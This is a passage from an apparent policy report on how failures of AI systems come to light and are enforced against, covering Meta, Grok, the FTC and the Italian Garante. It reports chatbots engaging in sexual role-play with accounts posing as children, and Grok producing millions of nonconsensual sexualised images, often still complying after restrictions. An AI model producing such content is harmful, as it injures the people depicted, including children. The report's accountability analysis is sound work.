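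### Documents from inside Meta and the Dutch tax office

A company can dismiss a reporter's test as unrepresentative. When *The Wall Street Journal* reported in April 2025 that Meta's chatbots had joined in sexual role-play with test accounts posing as children, Meta called the tests "manufactured". In August, Reuters published details from Meta's internal chatbot rules, a document of more than 200 pages. The rules prohibited explicit sexual descriptions in role-play with children but allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages after Reuters asked about them.

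The rules were Meta's own, so it could hardly call them manufactured. They show that staff had considered how to handle such conversations and approved an answer, but not how often the conversations took place. It is not known who first recognised the problem. The 44 attorneys general who warned chatbot makers that month cited the rules, and in September the FTC demanded information from Meta and other companies.

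In the Netherlands, reporters took up the story late and relied on people who had been fighting the tax office for years. The office wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and demanded repayments, which for some families ran to tens of thousands of euros. From 2013 it also used a model that scored applications for risk, with nationality as one factor. In 2014 it stopped payments to roughly 300 families who used one childminding agency in Eindhoven. The parents knew they hadn't cheated, but no single family could see the pattern. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer whose husband ran the agency, had many of their files and could see that her clients had received much the same treatment and that most of them came from migrant families.

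The national ombudsman criticised the tax office over these cases in August 2017. From 2018, Jan Kleinnijenhuis of the newspaper *Trouw* and Pieter Klein of the broadcaster RTL Nieuws investigated together, and two members of parliament pressed ministers for documents. The data protection authority found in July 2020 that the risk model had used nationality. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The data protection authority fined the tax office €2.75 million in December 2021 for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data, and another €3.7 million in April 2022 over a separate fraud blacklist.

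The parents and González Pérez detected the false accusations, but they could not see the model. A family could learn that the office had stopped its payments without knowing that software had helped choose whom to check.

### Which failures make a story

ProPublica could show its first test in a screenshot that readers could understand without statistics. The skew in ad delivery was arguably more serious, since it could affect every landlord's ads, even those meant to reach everybody. Finding it took dozens of ad campaigns and a way to estimate users' race, which Facebook did not report. News organisations sometimes do such work, but universities are better suited to it.

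Secrecy also makes a story more newsworthy. Clearview's app would have been less of a scoop if police had announced that they were using it, although its effect on privacy would have been much the same. A reporter would struggle to interest an editor in a moderately inaccurate hiring tool that an obscure company uses openly, even if the tool denies thousands of people an interview.

The Dutch parents suffered enormous harm, but a newspaper that took up one family's case had to consider whether the tax office was right about that family. González Pérez's files made the story easier to believe because so many families in them told it independently. Reuters gained similar confidence in its Rite Aid story by visiting dozens of stores and interviewing staff.

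### How long it took, and whether the story was the cause

| Case | Deployment | First notice | First publication or complaint | Official action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook targeting | 2014 to 2016 | October 2016 | October 2016 | August 2018 (HUD complaint) |
| Clearview | By August 2019 | By November 2019 | January 2020 | 2021 (French order to stop) |
| Cox Media Group | By December 2023 | December 2023 | December 2023 | August 2026 (final orders) |
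| Evolv | 2019 | By 2022 | 2022 | November 2024 (FTC lawsuit and settlement) |
| Dutch benefits | 2013 | 2014 | By August 2017 | December 2021 (first fine) |
| Meta guidelines | Unknown | Unknown | August 2025 | September 2025 (information demand) |

Companies reacted much faster than authorities. Facebook announced changes in two weeks, and Meta deleted the passages before the article was published. The enforcement actions against Facebook, Clearview, Cox and Evolv took roughly two years or more. But a quick change does not always fix the problem, as ProPublica's second round of ads showed.

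Only Italy stated that press reports had led it to open a case. The attorneys general's letter comes close because it cites Meta's guidelines, but it is a warning, not an enforcement action. HUD's announcement of its charge mentions no news report. According to ProPublica, HUD opened its first inquiry after the 2016 article but closed it without acting, so the article alone was not enough to bring about enforcement.

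The examples in HUD's charge also closely resemble those in ProPublica's 2017 ads. The charge alleges that advertisers could exclude parents, people born outside the US, people interested in accessibility and whole neighbourhoods. ProPublica's ads had excluded mothers of high school children, expats from Argentina, people interested in wheelchair ramps and the parts of Brooklyn where minorities were the majority. But the housing groups had sued in the meantime with similar allegations, and HUD may have taken its examples from them or tried the ad menu itself. ProPublica's reporting probably contributed to the charge, perhaps through that lawsuit.

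The FTC is not known to have said what prompted its actions against Cox and Evolv, so the evidence is mostly the order of events. Press coverage is a more plausible trigger for the Cox case, because the FTC acted on the same claims that 404 Media had publicised, and the people supposedly being recorded had no way to check them. A business that had bought the service could still have complained privately. The Evolv case had more possible sources, including schools that could have reported stabbings or constant false alarms. Under this report's rule, the trigger in both cases remains unknown.

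## Outside researchers, campaign groups and required audits

ProPublica showed with a single ad that Facebook let advertisers exclude people by race. Measuring how often a system fails takes far more tests, and academics and campaign groups do much of that work. People use the word "auditing" both for this work and for checks that a law requires and the company pays for. Outside testers decide what to examine and can publish the results, but they usually don't have the company's data. A hired auditor may get the data, but the law and the contract determine which questions the auditor asks.

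### How an outside test works

The basic method is to send a system many inputs that differ in one respect and compare the outputs. Ali and colleagues did this by buying Facebook ads with identical targeting but different pictures. Testers can also send inputs with known correct answers and compare error rates across groups, or repeat a test later to see whether the system has changed.

*Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, is the best-known early example. They collected 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries and labelled each by sex and skin tone. They then used the photographs to test programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guessed whether a face was male or female. The programs misclassified at most 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women. This gap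 was not visible in the programs' overall accuracy, which was between about 88 and 94 percent.

All three companies released new versions within seven months. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test, the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5 percent at Microsoft, 4.1 percent at Face++ and 17 percent at IBM. They also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had left out, and found error rates of 31.4 and 22.5 percent for darker-skinned women. This suggests that being named in the study had an effect, though two companies are a small comparison group. No regulator is known to have taken enforcement action over these error rates.

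### The Grok images

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on Musk's social network X. Users could reply to someone's photo and ask Grok to alter it, and Grok would post the new picture publicly. The company gave all users image creation and editing in December 2025, according to a lawsuit Virginia later filed (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI*, Associated Press). On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. The account posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before, according to *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). Many users had asked it to undress women and children.

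The women had an unusually good chance of finding out that their photos had been altered. In *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the research group AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok. About 95 percent were replies, and 97.5 percent of those replies came from someone other than the original poster. A woman who had posted a photo of herself could therefore find the altered version below it, whereas she might never have known if a stranger had used a private app.

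It isn't known who noticed first. The technology site 404 Media had reported in May 2025 that Grok would undress women in public replies, so the weakness was already known when the company gave everyone the new tools.

Researchers could study the images without sending Grok any requests because its account had published them. For most researchers, this was also the only lawful way to study the images of children, since in many countries it is a crime to make such an image even as a test.

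### How many images, and how sure the counts are

Three groups looked at large collections of Grok's images:

| Who counted | Period | Images examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 | 53% showed people in minimal attire |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | 525,000 | At least 41% were sexualised images of women |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000, chosen at random | 65% were sexualised images of anyone |

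The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that researches online abuse, found 12,995 sexualised images in its sample of images posted by Grok, including 101 that appeared to show children, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. From this sample, it estimated that about 3 million of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok posted over the period were sexualised, including more than 23,000 that appeared to show children.

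A random sample of 20,000 is large enough to make chance a minor problem for the first estimate. The 95 percent range for the share is

0.65 ± 1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35 / 20,000) ≈ 0.65 ± 0.007

or about 2.97 to 3.03 million images. The estimate for children is much less certain because it rests on 101 images. Chance alone could plausibly have put the expected number in such a sample anywhere between 82 and 123, which corresponds to about 19,000 to 28,000 images in total.

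All three groups used AI models to sort the images, and sorting mistakes could matter more than sampling error. If CCDH's tool missed 5 percent of the sexualised images and wrongly flagged 15 percent of the others, a true share of 62.5 percent would show up as 65 percent. The estimated total would then be about 115,000 too high, nearly four times the margin of error from sampling. Bouchaud checked 100 images by hand and reports that they confirmed the shares, but a check of that size can be off by about ten percentage points either way. Age is even harder to judge, because the researchers and their models had to guess it from appearance.

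The definitions also differ. CCDH counted a person in underwear or swimwear as sexualised. Conger and colleagues counted only women and describe their estimate as conservative. If women made up 81 percent of CCDH's sexualised images, as they did of the people in minimal attire in Bouchaud's collection, CCDH's estimate would include about 2.4 million images of women, compared with at least 1.8 million in the newspaper's estimate. The remaining gap is probably due to differences in what each group counted as sexualised. Another researcher put the sexualised share at 85 percent, according to TechSpot.

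The AI detection company Copyleaks counted roughly one nonconsensual sexualised image per minute on 31 December, according to Indicator, while CCDH's estimate works out at about 190 sexualised images per minute. This even larger discrepancy arises because Copyleaks was describing only the stream of images it had observed. Such a count is a minimum unless the researcher knows what fraction of the whole stream it covers.

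None of the three large counts measured consent. heise online's *Analyses* called the images "deepfakes", but nobody can tell from a picture alone whether the person in it agreed to the change, or whether the original already showed swimwear. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) repeats CCDH's figure for children as "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. That figure was a central estimate, so the true number could be lower, and it covered sexualised images of people who looked like children, some of which may not meet a legal definition of abuse material.

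These uncertainties hardly affect the case against X. An authority needs to know that the failure was real and widespread, and the counts are more than good enough to show that. Even the lowest estimate is well over a million images in nine days, and Bouchaud, checking by hand, found 30 images of girls and young women in minimal attire, some of them very young.

### What X and the authorities did

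X restricted Grok's image creation to some paying users on 8 January and later stopped the Grok account on X from putting real people in revealing clothing. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* dates the second change to 14 January. The separate Grok app and website still let people make sexual images in private.

Reuters reporters then tested the new restrictions by asking Grok to sexualise photos of themselves and colleagues, often telling it that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82 percent) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67 percent) later that month, which showed that the restrictions were not working well. Chance could explain a drop of that size with so few requests (z is about 1.6). The reporters would have needed about 140 requests in each round to detect such a change reliably.

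Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok on 10 and 11 January, within two weeks of the surge. Investigations elsewhere followed quickly but have moved slowly since:

| Authority | First step | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator | Investigation, 12 January 2026 | Open; no provisional finding by 14 October |
| California's attorney general | Investigation, 14 January | No lawsuit or settlement publicly known |
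| European Commission | Investigation, 26 January | Undecided on 3 December |
| Attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon | Lawsuits, 23 November | Pending |

Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) attributes the opening of the case to "widespread reports" about Grok but names none of them. AI Forensics published *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) on 5 January, a week before the case opened, so it could have been among these reports. The estimates from CCDH and *The New York Times* came out on 22 January, too late to have prompted Ofcom or California but four days before the Commission acted. The women and other X users had already made the problem public, and researchers probably gave the authorities a better idea of its scale.

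Ofcom welcomed X's changes in January but kept the case open (Ofcom, 2026). In February it decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction and announced that its staff would test X and Grok from their own accounts (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). The inquiry revealed a different failure, in which accounts without proof of age could sometimes reach pornography on X. X fixed this, and in October Ofcom dropped the child-protection part of the case, without making a finding, to concentrate on illegal content. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that Ofcom will now decide whether X met its duties. Ofcom can fine the company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

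California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened his investigation on 14 January, according to a report by the campaign group Common Sense Media (2026) on Grok's risks to children. Two days later he sent xAI a letter demanding that it stop producing and distributing the images.

The Commission's case concerns what X did before the images appeared. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. According to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission is investigating whether X submitted a special risk assessment before adding Grok's functions. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She concludes that Grok was part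 of X, or closely enough related to belong in the reports, though X may argue that it is a separate service.

Virginia and Oregon sued under their consumer protection laws. Virginia alleges that the companies "stripped out industry-standard safeguards" to promote Grok. The Oregon Department of Justice accuses them of promoting X and Grok as safe (*Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok*, 2026). Grok's developer, now a SpaceX subsidiary, told Rankin that "bad actors" had misused the tool and that it had promptly tightened protections. No court has ruled on the allegations.

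### What limits outside testers

Researchers could easily count the images in this case because Grok's account posted them publicly. When people generate images in the app, outsiders see only what somebody later shares. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works against child sexual abuse material, found sexual images of children aged 11 to 13 that users had made with the app, according to Indicator, but nobody outside the company can say how many there are. X's restrictions on the public account may have reduced the total number of images, but they also reduced how many researchers could see, so a fall in public images doesn't prove an equal fall in the total.

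Even public posts can be hard to collect in bulk. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers effective access to public data (eucrim). Marsh says in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research by his organisation, AlgorithmWatch, into sexualised images on the platform. On 15 July 2026 the Commission accepted X's proposed remedies for the violations behind the fine, according to Satellifacts' *DSA : Bruxelles accepte les mesures correctives du réseau social X*. X is still fighting the fine, and the US government has said it will join the challenge, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

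Researchers who collect data without permission can be sued. X sued CCDH in 2023 over how the group gathered data for a report on hate speech. A judge dismissed the suit, but X's appeal was still pending in January 2026. A campaign group with fewer resources might have dropped the research rather than pay for a defence. In December 2025, the US government barred CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, and four other Europeans from the country, accusing them of pushing platforms to censor Americans. Ahmed, who lives in the United States, went to court to prevent his deportation.

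Testers need fake accounts to compare how a website treats people who differ in one respect, but websites often prohibit them in their terms of service. In *Sandvig v. Barr*, researchers who wanted to test hiring websites for discrimination feared prosecution under the US computer crime law. A federal judge ruled in 2020 that breaking a website's terms does not by itself violate that law. The site can still close the accounts or sue for breach of contract, so researchers have asked for legal protection.

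A tester who wants to report a weakness privately may find that the company has no channel for it. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) looked for the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. These policies tell outsiders how to report a weakness and often promise not to sue people who follow the rules. Of the 264 companies, 96 (36 percent) had no reporting channel, and only 48 explicitly addressed AI security.

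The policies are far more likely to cover reports of theft than of harm. Extracting a company's model was in scope in 90 percent of the policies that stated whether it was covered, compared with 45 percent for harmful output, 27 percent for getting around safeguards and 17 percent for made-up answers. Yet when Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 320 public incidents involving these companies, they found that most of the incidents concerned harmful or unsafe content.

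Companies draw this distinction because a security hole usually has a specific fix, whereas a chatbot can produce a harmful answer in endless ways, and a company that paid for each example might get more reports than it could handle. But the policy and its promise of legal protection would often not cover someone who found that a hiring tool ranked women lower or that a chatbot encouraged a delusion. That person could then only go to a newspaper or a regulator, or keep quiet.

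### New York City's hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has allowed employers to screen candidates with an automated tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The employer or the vendor pays the auditor.

The main number in the audit is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. The auditor has to calculate it by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. An invented example with 500 applicants in each of four groups shows why the combinations matter:

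| | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 170 (34%) | 200 (40%) | 200 (40%) | 130 (26%) |
| Impact ratio | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.65 |

The tool selects 37 percent of men and 33 percent of women, an impact ratio of 0.89. It also selects 37 percent of white applicants and 33 percent of Black applicants. Both ratios are above 0.8, the usual rule-of-thumb minimum, but the ratio for Black women is 0.65. Buolamwini and Gebru had also found the highest error rates among women with darker skin.

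The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.65 has complied and can keep using the tool. But publishing that ratio also gives rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination claim.

Few employers have published audits or notices. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Mika Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audits, or 4.6 percent, and 13 notices to candidates, but could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law. The law covers only tools that replace human judgement or substantially assist it. The city's rules interpret this narrowly, so a tool generally counts only if its output outweighs every other factor or can overrule a person. Each employer decides whether its own tool meets this definition. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer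 has no such tool, has decided the law doesn't apply, or is ignoring it.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and has relied mainly on complaints, of which it received two between July 2023 and June 2025. New York's State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported in December 2025 that the department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and three quarters never reached the right office.

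The 17 violations the Comptroller found are only potential, since nobody has tested them in a hearing. But the choice of companies can't explain why the department found one and the Comptroller found 17. The gap suggests that the department was missing violations it could have found. It also suggests that the few complaints the department received weren't evidence of compliance, since a candidate who doesn't know that a tool ranked her has no reason to complain about a missing audit.

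### Why hired auditors rarely start a case

None of the enforcement actions described so far is known to have begun with a report from an auditor the company had hired. Rite Aid's outside assessors were there to check data security, and there is no sign that any of them raised the false matches. But auditors paid by the company can still be useful, since they exposed some of the corporate frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied.

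Audits could be preventing failures. An employer that sees a poor ratio in a draft audit might fix or drop the tool before it harms an applicant and leads to a case. This probably happens sometimes, but with only 18 published audits among 391 employers, it is unlikely to explain the absence of cases across the market. It would also be hard to prove, because mostly good published ratios could mean either that employers repaired their tools or that those with bad ratios decided the law did not cover them.

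Confidentiality can keep the results of bias testing from outsiders. Workday was able to withhold its bias-testing data from the plaintiffs because its lawyers had directed the work. Local Law 144 requires publication of only a summary, and the auditor doesn't have to send the results to the city. By contrast, auditors of listed companies in the United States must report suspected illegal acts to the company's management. If a serious one goes uncorrected, they must tell the board, and the SEC must then be told. A bias auditor who finds something alarming can tell the client, but the contract may forbid telling anyone else.

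The audits also check too little, and this explanation has the most direct evidence. Local Law 144 doesn't require any comparison by age or disability. An audit of iTutorGroup's software under the New York rules could have found similar selection rates for men and women and for every racial group without checking age, the basis of the EEOC's case. The required audit also wouldn't test Derek Mobley's age discrimination claim against Workday.

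Even where the law requires a comparison between groups, the audit can miss a disparity in who gets interviewed. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose that 1,000 people from each of two groups apply, and 520 from one group and 480 from the other score in the top half. The impact ratio is 480 / 520 = 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top 200, and 140 of them come from the first group and 60 from the second, the ratio for interviews is 60 / 140 = 0.43, but the published ratio would still be 0.92.

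Auditors may not get the data they need. Lara Groves, Jacob Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts for *Auditing Work* (2024) and heard that employers and vendors were often reluctant to share data. Companies hired by developers to evaluate their frontier models also depend on those developers for access.

The EU has found the same weakness in the reports that platforms write about themselves. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (2026) describes preliminary findings in which the Commission called Meta's assessment of the risks to children under 13 "incomplete and arbitrary", partly because Meta had not adequately considered outside evidence. CCDH produces such evidence, so it has an interest in this criticism, but X's reports also support the criticism. The Digital Services Act also makes X pay for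 a yearly independent audit, but an auditor who started from X's own list of risks would have found no entry for Grok.

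## Regulators that go looking: information demands, sweeps and crash reports

Hired auditors depend on what their clients show them, but a regulator can compel a company to hand over documents without waiting for a complaint. Most of the authorities described so far still acted on failures that customers, reporters or researchers had already noticed. An authority can look for failures nobody has brought to it by asking a company to prove what it advertises, opening an investigation on its own initiative, or requiring a whole industry to report certain events.

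### Asking a company for its evidence

US companies must have evidence for their claims before they advertise them. An FTC lawyer who reads that a product is 98 percent accurate can therefore ask for the test behind the number, without finding a disappointed customer or testing the product. If the company never ran an adequate test, the claim breaks the law even if the product works.

The Arizona company Workado sold a tool for telling whether a person or an AI had written a text. Its website claimed 98.3 percent accuracy on text from ChatGPT, Claude and other chatbots, and said the tool was trained on blog posts, essays and Wikipedia. According to the FTC's complaint in *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the company had taken a free model from the internet that students in Norway had built for an undergraduate thesis. The students had trained it only on abstracts of academic papers, half written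 by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado never tested the model on marketing copy, which was most of what its customers submitted.

The students had, however, tested their model on non-academic text and published the results. Its accuracy there was 74.5 percent at best, and it recognised only 53.2 percent of the AI-written texts. If both figures come from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the share h of human texts that it classified correctly follows from

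0.745 = (0.532 + h) / 2, so h = 0.958

The model would have caught 266 of 500 AI texts and wrongly flagged 21 of 500 human texts, whereas a coin toss would flag about 250 of each. Chris Mufarrige, who heads the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said the product "did no better than a coin toss", but that is roughly true only for AI-written text. The FTC press release also gives 53 percent as the accuracy on general-purpose content, although the complaint defines accuracy as the share of all texts classified correctly. Workado's claim was far off either way, but the 53 percent doesn't measure how often the tool flags honest work, which a student accused of cheating needs to know.

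According to the complaint, the advertisements ran from "at least November 2022" to June 2024. Some of the quoted wording must be later than November 2022, because it mentions GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. The FTC's oldest copy of the website is from 3 October 2023. The case's file number begins with 23, which means that staff opened the matter by the end of September 2023, under the convention described for Rite Aid. The students had the damaging results, but nothing suggests that they knew about Workado's advertising. The FTC is the first body known to have compared the results with the advertising.

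According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the company must describe its evidence on its website within a day of making a claim about such a product. Competitors and customers can then compare the claim with the evidence themselves.

IntelliVision, which makes facial recognition software for home security systems, advertised "zero gender or racial bias" from late 2018 to early 2024. The FTC's *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp* alleges that the company had no tests to support this claim. IntelliVision had submitted its algorithms to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory, in 2019, 2022 and 2023, and NIST's public test results showed error rates that differed by sex and region of birth. The company also told trade customers that its accuracy was among the highest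 on the market, but in December 2023 its algorithms were not in NIST's top 100 for avoiding one common error, failing to match two pictures of the same person.

IntelliVision said it had trained the software on millions of faces. The FTC alleges that the company used pictures of about 100,000 people and generated variants of those pictures. The variants could bring the total to millions of images, but they would still show the same 100,000 or so people.

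The bias claim was harder to assess because people disagree about what makes a system unbiased. Andrew Ferguson, then one of the FTC's five commissioners, supported the case but did not want the agency to define bias as unequal error rates. In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), he argued that because IntelliVision had not defined the word, it had to substantiate every reasonable reading of it, including equal error rates. Ferguson describes the differences in error rates as racial, but the NIST results cited in the complaint are by region of birth, which is only a rough stand-in for race.

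### The robot lawyer

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". It promised "ironclad" demand letters and a tool that, given only an email address, would check a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations. The FTC's *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc* alleges that the company never tested whether the service worked like a human lawyer and retained no lawyers to check its output. A subscriber who wanted to sue over an assault could give the chatbot only a short phrase about it. The chatbot answered anything else the subscriber typed with a note about profile settings, and the service then produced a half-page letter.

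DoNotPay subscribers could see that something was wrong, unlike an advertiser reading Workado's accuracy figure. The FTC says subscribers complained that the service ignored important legal issues and generated unusable documents, but it doesn't date the complaints. The State Bar of California had opened an investigation in November 2021, but its concern was whether DoNotPay was practising law without a licence, rather than whether it did legal work badly.

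The earliest dated evidence of the false claims comes from Kathryn Tewson, a paralegal. ABA Journal's *Inside the claims against DoNotPay's Joshua Browder* reports that Browder, the company's founder, wrote on Twitter that he had used AI to create a subpoena for a police officer in a traffic case, and that the post disappeared after Tewson asked who had signed it. She tested DoNotPay's products and published her findings on 24 January 2023. LawNext's *Paralegal Kathryn Tewson on Her Quest for Accountability from DoNotPay* (2023) reports that Browder soon announced he was taking those products down.

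The FTC's earliest dated copies of DoNotPay's website are from 13 March 2023, seven weeks after Tewson's posts. It is not known whether the agency was acting on her posts, a subscriber's complaint, the State Bar's file or something else. It announced the case in September 2024 as part of Operation AI Comply, a sweep of five actions against companies that used AI or advertised it. A sweep can be an inspection of a whole market or a batch of separate cases that an agency announces together. DoNotPay's file number shows that its case was already at least a year old when the FTC announced it. According to the FTC, the final order required the company to pay $193,000 and notify its subscribers.

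### When the company does have a number

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarises patients' records for hospital staff, could point to a method behind its accuracy claims. It advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001 percent and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000, which are the same threshold. A hallucination is a false statement that the AI made up. The Texas Attorney General concluded that Pieces had made deceptive claims about accuracy and settled with the company in September 2024.

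A rate that low is very hard to demonstrate. If reviewers check n randomly chosen summaries and find no severe hallucinations, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n, the usual 95 percent upper confidence limit. To show that the rate is below 1 per 100,000, reviewers would therefore have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucinations.

Pieces told Healthcare Dive that it picked summaries at random, had a second AI flag possible severe hallucinations, and sent the flagged summaries to a physician. This saves physicians a lot of reading, but they never see the errors that the second AI misses. If it misses half of the severe hallucinations, a true rate of 1 in 50,000 will look like 1 in 100,000. To correct for this, Pieces would need physicians to read a sample of the summaries that the second AI didn't flag. It is not publicly known whether Pieces did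 this.

Texas called the figures "likely inaccurate" but published no estimate of its own. Pieces denied wrongdoing, stood by its rate and pointed out that the industry has no standard for classifying such errors. It also accused the attorney general of misrepresenting the agreement, according to Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement*. Pieces paid nothing. It must define any metric it advertises and explain how the metric is calculated, or hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim, according to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024). The definition matters because the attorney general quoted the rate without specifying what the 100,000 counts, and one severe error per 100,000 sentences would be a much weaker promise than one per 100,000 summaries.

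| Company | What it claimed | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Workado | 98.3% accuracy on many kinds of text | A test on academic text; the developers' best result elsewhere was 74.5% |
| IntelliVision | No gender or racial bias; among the most accurate | No supporting tests; NIST results that pointed the other way |
| DoNotPay | Performance like a human lawyer's | No test of the claim |
| Pieces | Under 1 severe hallucination per 100,000 | Its own review system, whose results Texas doubted |

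In the three FTC cases, the lack of a test was enough to establish a violation. This method requires little effort from the agency, but it works only when a company has made a claim specific enough to need proof. Rite Aid didn't advertise the accuracy of its face matching to shoppers, so the FTC had no such claim to check. The method also finds missing evidence more reliably than it finds bad products. An otherwise careful company could be caught for advertising a good product before testing it, while a company that makes only vague promises about a bad product might never receive a request.

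### Italy's block on ChatGPT

European data protection authorities can open a case without a complaint, in what is called an own-initiative investigation, but others may still have noticed the failure first. Italy's Garante opened one into Clearview after reading press reports, and its two best-known chatbot cases also began with events that others had seen.

On 20 March 2023, a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI fixed it, and ten days later the Garante ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) says the Garante cited the breach and concerns about OpenAI's legal basis for using personal data, its privacy information and its lack of age checks. OpenAI suspended ChatGPT in Italy. On 11 April the Garante agreed to lift the order if the company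 made changes.

Users found the breach when they saw strangers' chat titles, but they couldn't tell whether OpenAI had a legal basis for training its models on personal data. The Garante had to question the company to find that out. The breach led the regulator to failures that were less visible and arguably more important. The Garante also alleged that OpenAI had never notified it of the breach, although EU law normally requires notification within 72 hours.

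The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million on 2 November 2024 and announced the fine in December. It also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. In March 2025 a court in Rome suspended both measures, requiring a bank guarantee to suspend the fine. The court annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026.

The court ruled on jurisdiction, without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under the EU's "one-stop-shop" rule, a company with an establishment in the EU deals mainly with that country's authority. OpenAI had none when the Garante started its case, so any national authority could act. On 15 February 2024, Ireland's authority recognised OpenAI's new Irish subsidiary as its EU establishment. The court held that a pending case must then move to the new lead authority unless the old one has already made a final decision, and the Garante made its decision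 almost nine months after Ireland's recognition.

The Garante reasonably countered that the violations it was punishing had ended before February 2024 and that it had sent the material on continuing ones to Ireland. According to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), the court replied that this would force judges to examine the violations before they knew who had the power to investigate them. Other countries' authorities had already sent their files to Ireland.

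The allegations now fall to the Irish authority, but the Rome court did not say whether or when that authority must decide them. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that the Garante had removed its decision from its website. A count of only the fines still in force would omit this case, even though it took ChatGPT offline throughout Italy.

### Replika

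Replika, an app from the US company Luka, lets people create a virtual companion that can act as a friend, therapist or romantic partner. The Garante blocked it on 2 February 2023, almost two months before it blocked ChatGPT. The case followed press reports and preliminary fact-finding by the Garante, according to EDPB's *AI*, a summary of the later decision. When the Garante announced the block, it said it had tried the app itself.

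In April 2025 the Garante fined Luka €5 million. It found that until the day of the block, Luka had identified no legal basis for processing users' data and had no age checks, although the company said minors could not use the service. Luka later added an age check, which the Garante's technical assessment also found deficient. The age check was added after the press reports that prompted the case, so the Garante may well have been the first to notice its flaws.

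Luka has challenged the fine in court, and Garante Privacy's *AI* announced a second investigation into how it trained the model.

### Earnest's lending model

Massachusetts used its powers to pursue a failure that loan applicants had almost no way of seeing. In July 2025 its attorney general, Andrea Joy Campbell, announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company that used an automated model to help decide who got a loan and on what terms.

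One input was the cohort default rate of the applicant's college, which is the share of its former students who default on their federal loans within a set period. An applicant who had never missed a payment could therefore lose points because other former students had defaulted. Black and Hispanic students disproportionately attend colleges with high default rates, and Campbell alleged that the input disadvantaged them in approvals and loan terms. She also alleged that Earnest failed to test its models for disparate impact and used a rule that automatically rejected applicants without at least a green card (US permanent residency).

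The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency, had already warned in 2012 that lenders' use of these rates could harm minority borrowers. Anyone who knew which inputs Earnest used could have predicted the problem without any applicant data. Applicants didn't know the inputs, but the attorney general could demand them and the records.

Campbell is not known to have said what prompted the investigation, so we don't know what triggered it or who or what first detected the alleged problem. Earnest settled, and no court tested the allegations. By then federal agencies had orders to give disparate impact cases low priority.

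### Making companies report crashes

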